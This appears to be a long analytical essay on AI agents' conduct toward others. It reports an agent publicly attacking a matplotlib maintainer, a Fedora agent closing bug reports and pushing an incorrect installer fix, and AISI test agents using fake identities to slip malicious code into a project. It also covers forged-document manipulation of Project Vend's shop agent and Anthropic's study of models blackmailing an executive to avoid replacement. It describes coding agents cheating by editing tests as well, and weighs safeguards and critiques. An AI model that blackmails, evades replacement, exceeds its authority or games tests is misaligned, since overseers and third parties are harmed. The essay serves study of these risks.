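Matplotlib's code of conduct sets standards of respectful behaviour for contributors. Shambaugh told the agent that its personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban. He held back because the situation was so new, and wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. It was not publicly known at that point who had deployed this one.

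OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, so no company could switch the agent off remotely. Its users do not have to register anywhere. Even Moltbook, a social network for such agents, asked only for an unverified account on X. If matplotlib had banned the agent, its unknown operator would have lost only one account, as with a block on Wikipedia. The attack would also have stayed online, because it was on the agent's own website.

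When the news site Ars Technica reported on the affair, it attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. A reporter had used AI, which made them up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error in a statement that drew more than 1,300 comments, and the reporter apologised publicly. Shambaugh took this as a sign that reputation still holds people accountable, because readers knew whom to blame and the people concerned had reputations to lose. He had no such remedy against the agent. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had read its blog instead of his.

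The agent later disputed that its operator was responsible. It wrote that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can only add a line to an agent's instructions. An operator can also turn the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the account stopped being active on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. He wants laws that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, an idea that several of the legal proposals develop.

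### Fedora and the contributor with a history

Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, had trouble with an agent that used a real contributor's account. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to the contributor about odd activity in the project's bug tracker, where users report faults and developers record their responses. The It's FOSS article *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes what he found.

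The agent had assigned dozens of reports to the account, although the contributor didn't maintain the software and couldn't fix it within Fedora. It closed other reports as soon as somebody had proposed a fix, before the fix reached Fedora's users. It dismissed some reports as not being bugs, with explanations that repeated the complaint or sounded plausible but were wrong. A user whose report is closed this way may still have the fault while the developers believe they have dealt with it.

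It also sent an incorrect fix to the team behind Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept offering new justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the change. This persistence worked where MJ Rathbun's attempt to shame a maintainer had failed. The team later reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in version 45.5 of the installer. A team member recalled that they had spent a lot of time on what looked like an eager newcomer, whose replies were a little strange but always plausible.

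The contributor replied that someone had stolen his login details. It's FOSS accepts that explanation, but Williamson was less sure. He thought the contributor might have run the agent himself, or that an intruder might still control the account and be writing the replies. He had found nothing that looked outright malicious. According to a summary in Tux Machines' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, Fedora withdrew the account's group privileges, and the motive remained unknown. The agent's goal is therefore unclear, but its actions got in the way of people trying to keep accurate records and ship a working installer.

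Fedora had already adopted a policy in 2025 that holds human contributors fully accountable for AI-assisted work and requires them to be open about using AI tools. If the account was stolen, the policy was no help, because the person it held accountable had done nothing. Developers then resumed an argument over whether to require two-factor login, in which a password alone is not enough. They had discussed it in 2024, after an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool, but had only recommended it to one group of trusted packagers. Bugzilla, the bug tracker, has a separate account system that may not support two-factor login. A stronger login would also not stop a contributor from deliberately letting an agent act unsupervised.

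### Fake identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was the operator in a more serious case. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it gave several models cybersecurity challenges. AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with some of its misuse protections turned off, accounted for the other two. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used.

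In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI knew of no real-world harm from any of the runs. It was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage of its technical paper quoted by Willison.

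The agent was trying to solve a test, while the maintainer, a third party, wanted to keep harmful code away from the project's users. Unlike the other two operators, AISI could be identified, and it investigated its agents' actions and published what it found. This helps people prevent a repetition, but the maintainer had already stopped the code by then. We can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers would refuse, especially since one in the Fedora case gave in to an agent that was merely persistent.

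### Requiring a responsible human

matplotlib's rule lets a maintainer close an agent's pull request in a minute, without studying it. It also means that there is somebody to talk to when the code breaks later. The rule works if maintainers can recognise agents, and MJ Rathbun made no secret of being one. The agent in Fedora's installer project passed for a person for some time. Asking contributors to explain their code is also a weaker test than it used to be, since a language model can produce the explanation as well. In contrast to Wikipedia's approval process for bots, the maintainer decides separately about each change, so a well-behaved agent cannot earn general permission.

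The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has been more permissive. In April 2026 the project formally allowed AI-assisted code. Contributors must disclose the assistance, at first with an "Assisted-by" tag, and a human remains responsible for the code and any bugs or security problems it causes. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* describes these rules and quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who called AI "clearly a useful" tool. The new rule could build on a formal procedure, in place since 2004, in which contributors sign off on their code by name.

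Disclosure helps reviewers decide which code to check more closely, and responsibility gives contributors a reason to check their code before submitting it. Both depend on contributors being honest about their tools and caring about their reputations. Fedora's policy relied on the same idea, but the agent there operated under the name of someone else who had a good reputation.

Projects that require contributors to disclose AI help must also decide how much help counts. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a discussion among developers of the LLVM compiler project, one participant thought it excessive to require disclosure of any use. Such a rule could apply even to a programmer whose search engine answers a question about Python with a machine-written summary. The participant preferred Fedora's wording, under which people disclose "significant assistance". Brockmeier (2026)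 reported in March, in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*, that Debian, another Linux-based system, had debated AI contributions from mid-February and reached no decision.

### Limits on the number of proposals

Hosting sites can restrict contributions without finding out who wrote them. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* announced that projects could switch off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. Danjou called this a kill switch in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. It would have stopped MJ Rathbun from contributing to matplotlib, but also the beginners for whom Shambaugh had prepared the task. GitHub acknowledged that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most, and made the settings optional.

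GitHub later added a milder setting that lets a project cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once, with exemptions for people the project trusts. Pull requests that an agent opens for its user count towards the user's limit. With a cap of two, someone whose agent has written ten patches has to choose which two to submit first and wait for a decision before sending more. The contributor therefore does some of the sorting that would otherwise fall to the maintainer.

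The cap would have made no difference in the matplotlib case, because the agent had only one pull request open there. GitHub also concedes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a per-project limit does not stop someone from sending changes to hundreds of projects. It was still exploring controls for that.

GitHub's announcement offers only testimonials as evidence that the caps work. A maintainer of AutoGPT said the limit had made his team want to review pull requests again, and one from Homebrew, a tool for installing software, also praised it. OpenClaw's own project, which had received so many pull requests that it built bots to fight the spam, welcomed the feature too. None of them gave figures for reviewing time saved or good changes lost. GitHub reports that developers merged more than 90 million pull requests a month in 2026, up from about 25 million in January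 2023. These figures count only pull requests that maintainers accepted, so they show how much busier the site has become but not how much bad work arrives.

Some maintainers rely on personal trust instead. Under Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, newcomers can't take part until a trusted maintainer vouches for them. This makes it harder to contribute from a new account, but an agent that takes over an established account would start with the trust its owner had earned.

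### Shutting AI out

The moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where people present open-source projects, went much further on 24 October 2026 and banned any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". The forum doesn't decide what code enters a project, but it can deny a project an audience. According to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, a project must now also be at least a year old, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. Anyone who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception is permanently banned. The moderators linked that rule to an estimated 20 such requests a day, so they too were protecting volunteers' time.

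The minimum number of contributors excludes some developers who don't use AI. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without AI, and it had collected more than 300 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The package no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it. A newcomer's first project fails the age requirement, however carefully it was written.

The moderators also told people who don't speak English to find another community, because the moderators could not tell AI-written English from AI-translated English. Another moderator, who had learned of the rules only from the forum's notifications, publicly disagreed with this rule. The moderator who announced the ban admitted that there was no objective way to apply it, and left removals to the moderators' discretion. When users asked whether the Linux kernel was now unwelcome, he replied that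 it would meet the minimum requirements. The policy therefore seems to depend on whether the moderator reviewing a project thinks it looks machine-made. One user responded by founding a rival forum, r/TrueOpenSource.

How much a ban on AI contributions would lose depends on how many of them are good. Danjou cites an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, an infrastructure lead at the software company Voiceflow, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. This is one practitioner's impression, and the share probably differs a lot between projects and shifts as models improve. If the estimate were right and each review took half an hour, maintainers would spend five hours reviewing for every useful change. They might gladly do that to fix a serious security hole, but probably not to save seven microseconds.

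## A shop run by an AI and its human customers

In Project Vend, people put pressure on an agent, the reverse of the open-source cases. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The customers were Anthropic employees. Many wanted discounts or free goods, and some mainly wanted to see what they could get away with. Every shop has this conflict with its customers, because discounts reduce its profit, but Claude was worse at refusing than most shopkeepers are.

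### A month of discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop made up of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent running it, nicknamed Claudius, was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

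Customers rarely needed elaborate tricks to get a good deal from Claudius. It gave discount codes to people who pressed it on Slack, then let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item that had become a craze in the office. It quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. A large purchase of cubes caused the shop's steepest fall in value.

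Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. On a $4 item that cost the shop $3, that discount leaves no profit. One employee pointed out that 99 per cent of the customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Some of the losses came from carelessness that would have lost a human manager money too, even if no customer had haggled. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

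Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree to everything else. In an ordinary chat, the user is usually the model's principal. Claudius's customers were the other party to a sale, but it often treated them as if it worked for them.

### New staff and new procedures

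Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, covers the second phase. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with revised instructions. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Because the better models and several organisational changes were introduced over the same period, it is impossible to tell from the profits how much each change contributed. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

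One change was to improve the shop's records with a customer relationship system, which tracks customers, orders and deliveries. Claudius's inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item, so it no longer had to look up or remember the cost of a tungsten cube before setting a price. It could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering, which protected it from customers who might not pay.

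The experimenters also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time of any newly requested product with its research tools before answering the customer. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes and also credits the research tools, but gives no separate figure for either. The procedure probably helped because the price now depended on a supplier's website, which customers could not influence. Claudius also could not pay suppliers, so a human had to check each purchase.

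The most ambitious addition was a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model and acted as chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. After Seymour was added, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Seymour also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently.

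However, the chief executive approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, so it must have granted more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic reports these changes as proportions, so it is unclear whether the shop saved more on discounts than it lost on refunds. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive wasn't much help and may even have been a hindrance. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence", which the experimenters curbed with firmer instructions.

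Dividing the roles worked better. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and stopped outsourcing the engraving. Anthropic thinks the separation helped because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius had its own tools and handled its own kind of order, whereas Seymour mostly reconsidered decisions Claudius had already thought through.

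The agents still made mistakes in situations that no written procedure covered, and a person had to step in each time. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the witness as a security guard, although it had no authority to employ people and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department, then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

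### Journalists take over the board

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal newsroom try both versions of the system over three weeks. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine, describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The first version followed its rules strictly while only a few colleagues could talk to it, before Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists.

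One journalist, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and ordered it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and a live fish, and gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

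The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash in charge. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document in which the company's purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

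Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its priorities as the conversation filled the limited amount of text it could handle. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team, said this model had fewer protections than the models the company offers its users. Both points are reasons not to apply the result directly to commercial systems. The shop's cabinet also had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty.

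A later trial went better in one respect. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, before a conference. One of them had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as official. Vendo rejected it, but lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. The rejection is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how Vendo would cope with a patient series of 140 messages.

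### Would they have done this to a person?

The journalists knew they were testing a machine, and Anthropic wanted them to try to break it, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how real customers would treat an AI shopkeeper. *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, studied the question in nine controlled experiments in which people played economic games with either another human or an AI agent.

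The trust game is close to what happens in a shop that extends credit. For example, the first player can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives each player 3, or take 5 and leave the first player with nothing. Because the first player has already cooperated by then, a second player who takes the 5 can't claim to have been protecting themselves from a partner who might cheat.

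The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma, which the two diners faced over restaurant tables, and chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, so neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers designed the last game, Reciprocity, themselves.

Players expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but they cooperated with it less. This gap appeared only in games where a player could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, so it did not appear in the stag hunt. Players also felt much less guilty about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a human. They trusted the AI to be generous and took advantage of that, which counts against the idea that people treat machines badly because they distrust them.

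Karpus and colleagues later compared Japan with the United States in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), using the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. American participants again exploited artificial partners more than human ones. Japanese participants treated both about equally and reported similar guilt in each case. People's willingness to exploit machines therefore varies by country, so a shop agent that does well in Tokyo might lose money in San Francisco.

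These were short games with strangers, while Claudius dealt with the same customers every day. An office shop can also be more tempting than a game, because colleagues tell each other what worked. But the finding about guilt fits the shop well. Whoever funds the business pays for a free tungsten cube, yet the customer never has to ask that person for it.

### Shops with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two people. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, reports rising revenue but predicts that novelty will bring people in only once.

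An early conflict involved an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged more training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

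Two months before that, Petersson had told a business conference that such shops ran without human decision-makers. But humans started this dismissal process and made the final decision. Humans also protected the employees, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. An agent that is too lenient with customers can evidently also be too lenient with staff, which disadvantages colleagues who arrive on time.

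The employees don't always obey Luna either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk, Felix Carson, who sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. If the rent came out of that budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 decrease.

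Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same spring under an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café had made $5,700 in sales by May and had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on set-up. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

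In November the café was still losing money. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Kenh14's Vietnamese report, *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), attributes the poor results to Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food after seeing unsold pastries go to waste in the summer. That left packaged chocolate balls, and people who came in for lunch walked out. If the report is right, Mona reduced the waste it could measure but hurt the business.

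Mona and Luna made these losses without being tricked, so resistance to manipulation wouldn't have been enough to make either shop profitable. It is also unclear how much their operator minds the losses. The founders say they run the shops to learn what agents can do, while Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up. The shops could serve either purpose even with losses that would close an ordinary shop.

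### Which rules protected the profit

The most useful rules in Project Vend settled decisions outside the AI's conversations with customers. A visible purchase price, a compulsory check with suppliers and payment in advance all work the same way however persuasive the customer is. The evidence for these rules is mostly the experimenters' judgement, because they gave detailed figures for only one remedy, the AI chief executive, which they considered a disappointment.

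Long got around such rules by claiming the authority to change them. A pricing procedure doesn't help if a forged document can persuade the agent to suspend it. The shop needed a limit that the agent could not lift, such as a checkout that rejects any price below cost unless the operator approves it. Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist was such a limit.

A supervisor on the same model is a weak substitute for such a limit. Suppose a shopkeeper agent approves one bad request in five. If its supervisor makes mistakes just as often but independently, both approve one bad request in 25. If the supervisor makes exactly the same mistakes as the shopkeeper, both still approve one in five. Seymour was somewhere in between. Its separate instructions led it to refuse some requests that Claudius wanted to grant, but neither agent saw a problem with the onion contract, and Anthropic attributed the many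 blind spots they shared to their common model.

Using a different company's model might have caught the onion mistake. It would not necessarily have stopped the newsroom coup, because Seymour learned of the supposed board meeting from Claudius and discussed it with Claudius. A human manager who received minutes of such a meeting would probably have called a board member, and one message to Andon Labs would have been enough to check the claim. Proposals to separate powers among agents face the same difficulty, since a second agent can check the first only if it has another way to find out what is true.

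## A company assistant facing replacement

The agents in Project Vend hurt their operator by giving in too easily, but in an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, an AI agent resisted being replaced. It had access to a company's email and knew a compromising fact about the executive behind the decision, which it often tried to use for blackmail. An employee who objects to dismissal usually has a notice period, a grievance procedure and perhaps an employment tribunal, but the agent had no comparable protections.

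### The blackmail scene

Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to the email system of Summit Bridge, a firm it had invented along with its employees. Emails showed that the firm would soon shut the model down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The experimenters instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They didn't tell it to make threats, but it often warned Johnson that the affair would come out if the shutdown went ahead.

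Anthropic had already described a scenario of this kind in the system card for Claude 4, its report on the model's safety tests. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes that passage and notes that the later study covered 16 models. In the version with the most pressure, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic called the behaviour "agentic misalignment", meaning that an agent takes a harmful action rather than fail at its goal.

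To find out what triggered the blackmail, the experimenters separately varied whether the assistant's goal conflicted with the firm's and whether the assistant faced replacement. In some versions, they told it to make American industry more competitive, and it then read that the firm now preferred international cooperation. The firm either kept the assistant or planned to replace it with a newer model. In some versions the newer model would pursue the same goal, so the replacement would not hinder that goal.

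In *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a summary of the study, the law firm DLA Piper reports that either the goal conflict or the threat of replacement was enough to trigger harmful behaviour. The models behaved ethically when the experimenters removed both.

The goal conflict resembles the problems that incomplete contracts cause elsewhere. Summit Bridge gave its assistant a goal without adding that the firm might later change it. A human employee would assume this, but an agent that doesn't may defend last month's strategy against the people who set it. The missing instruction can't explain why an assistant resorted to blackmail when its successor would do the same job, because the threat didn't advance the goal. Anthropic later proposed that, in both cases, the models had learned from stories how an AI facing shutdown behaves.

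Forbidding the behaviour helped only partly. DLA Piper notes that instructions such as "do not blackmail" reduced it without ending it.

### Measures borrowed from personnel security

Organisations have long had to deal with trusted people who misuse their access, a problem security staff call insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI models, pointing out that a model inside an organisation can also pursue a goal the organisation didn't intend. A company can change the situation in which a model works, although it can't interview the model's former employers.

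Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human, an organisation that builds safeguards for AI agents, tried this in 2025 with the blackmail scene. *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions by making these* argues that even trusted employees face pressures and conflicts, so a well-run firm gives them a constructive way to respond, such as a grievance channel.

Her main safeguard was a reporting channel run by people outside the assistant's chain of command. If the assistant reported a concern, the channel guaranteed a pause and an independent review. She also tested a compliance notice, an email bulletin like those firms send to staff. The study covered ten models and 66,600 runs.

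Without any such measure, the models used blackmail in 38.73 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 1.21 per cent with the reporting channel and 0.85 per cent with both the channel and the notice. Adding the notice made little difference, but few cases remained for it to prevent. The rate without these measures is well below 96 per cent because it averages over all ten models and several versions of the scene.

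The channel was fictional, like the firm, and nobody reviewed anything. The study therefore measured how models respond to the promise of a review, but a real firm would also have to carry out the review.

### Why a channel might do more than an instruction

An instruction not to blackmail forbids one way of saving the assistant's goal without adding another, so the assistant might succeed only if it disobeys. A reporting channel gives it a permitted action that might also save the goal.

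Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping the replacement is worth 1 to the assistant's goal and failing to stop it is worth 0. Blackmail works 60 per cent of the time, but the assistant's training against threats imposes a penalty of 0.3. Blackmail is then worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while doing nothing is worth 0. An explicit ban might raise the penalty to 0.5, but blackmail would still be worth 0.1, more than doing nothing.

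Suppose the assistant can also report its objection to a reviewer, who stops the replacement one time in five. Reporting is then worth 0.2, which is more than blackmail is worth if the ban is also in force. Without the ban, the reviewer would have to side with the assistant more than three times in ten for reporting to be the better choice. If the reviewer can never change the outcome, reporting is worth no more than silence, so the guaranteed pause matters because a review that starts after the shutdown comes too late. A language model may not calculate anything like this, but the example illustrates how a ban and a reporting channel could each fail alone but work together.

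Wiser Human takes a similar idea from situational crime prevention, which changes the surroundings to make an offence less worthwhile. A simpler possible explanation is that the model infers what its employer expects from the description of a reporting channel, and acts accordingly.

Gomez (2026) studied the parts separately in a different kind of conflict, in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* She gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which could reject a correct answer. An agent could report the fault, accept a failed test, or cheat by writing in the expected answers or changing the test. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each set of conditions, giving 360 runs per row of the table.

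| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting channel | 15.0% |
| A detailed written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The channel and the policy | 5.3% |

Here the agents cheated less with only the written policy than with only the channel, so instructions aren't always the weaker remedy. The policy defined cheating and listed examples, whereas the short instruction gave only a definition. The agents were also in no danger of replacement, so they had less to gain from a review. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The two that still cheated were Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither.

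The channel in this study couldn't repair a test while the agent was working; it only confirmed that a report was waiting for human review. The agents that had both measures also read that reporting a task didn't count as failing it, which changed the outcome for them in another way. Gomez acknowledges that her prompts called reporting preferable to gaming the tests, so the study can't separate the effect of having the channel from the effect of the advice to use it.

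Agents could always have mentioned a faulty test in their final answer. They raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of the 1,800 runs, but in their final answers in only 12 per cent. A firm may therefore hear few of its assistant's concerns, even when the assistant is free to raise them. With the channel alone, agents filed a report in 16.4 per cent of runs, and adding the policy raised this to 26.4 per cent. Together, the channel and policy had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved, although the study could have missed a small effect.

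The reports were also accurate. All but one of the 154 named the actual fault, so a manager could have learned from them which tests to repair. An agent's reports about its own impending replacement might be less reliable because it has a stake in the outcome. Gomez cites research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Wiser Human worries that an agent might selectively report people who could later limit its autonomy.

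A guaranteed pause also lets any agent delay a decision it opposes. If a firm retires 200 assistants and each files a complaint that takes an hour to review, one reviewer needs five working weeks. The firm could limit each assistant to one complaint, or let the reviewer handle identical complaints together. Human grievance procedures have similar limits, partly because employees can also use them to gain time.

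### Objections to the experiment

The most detailed criticism, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute a few weeks after Anthropic's study. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. According to the paper, Anthropic concedes in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A high rate of blackmail in such a scenario reveals little about how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

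This is a good objection to treating 96 per cent as a forecast. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was also meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Because the researchers chose the scenario for its effect, it is a poor sample of office life.

Gomez's result supports the critics' point about the lack of options, because blackmail almost disappeared once the assistant had another option. It also makes the experiment more useful. If the behaviour depends so heavily on the options available, a firm can address it without waiting for a better model.

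Another objection is that the model was playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. The model may waver between them, and nobody would find that alarming.

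The comparison with an actor is convincing as a description of the model, but it is less reassuring for Johnson, because an agent with an email account sends real threats whatever part it is playing. The same applies to the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer after he rejected its code. But if role-play is the cause, developers should examine the stories models learn from, as Anthropic later did.

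Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies in this field lack proper control conditions, though they don't claim that every criticism applies to every study. This one applies only partly here, because Anthropic did compare the scene with versions that had no threat and no goal conflict. It didn't include the kind of harmless equivalent that the dessert example calls for, so we can't tell from the results how much of the behaviour depends on the melodrama.

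Results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real and sometimes that it was probably an evaluation. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it mentioned a test. This counts against the idea that the model made threats only because it knew they were harmless. It also means that a model could have a low blackmail rate because it recognised the test.

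Evaluators therefore look for remarks about being tested, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made such remarks less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and that GPT-5 never made them. But the evaluators could not see GPT-5's reasoning, and GPT-5 wrote little while working.

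*Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that experiments of this kind are unrealistic and should distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. It still considers the behaviour concerning enough to look for similar incidents outside the laboratory.

### Newer models

Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from its own models. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the company's agentic-misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026).

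Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Claude 4's later training should have suppressed the behaviour but didn't. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that almost all of the company's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When researchers repeated a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

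Demonstrations of good behaviour weren't enough either. Anthropic got better results by also teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour. It had the model advise people in ethical dilemmas and added stories about AI characters who behave well under pressure and explain why. NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* reports that these changes lowered the blackmail rate to about 3 per cent, and that later models reached zero.

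A developer that trains a model on stories about cornered AI systems and then tests it with another such story should expect a good score. The blackmail scene has also been public since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports that newer models rarely or never took the harmful action in that scene or in a related one about corporate espionage. These rates were too low to show whether the paper's own method helped, and it calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

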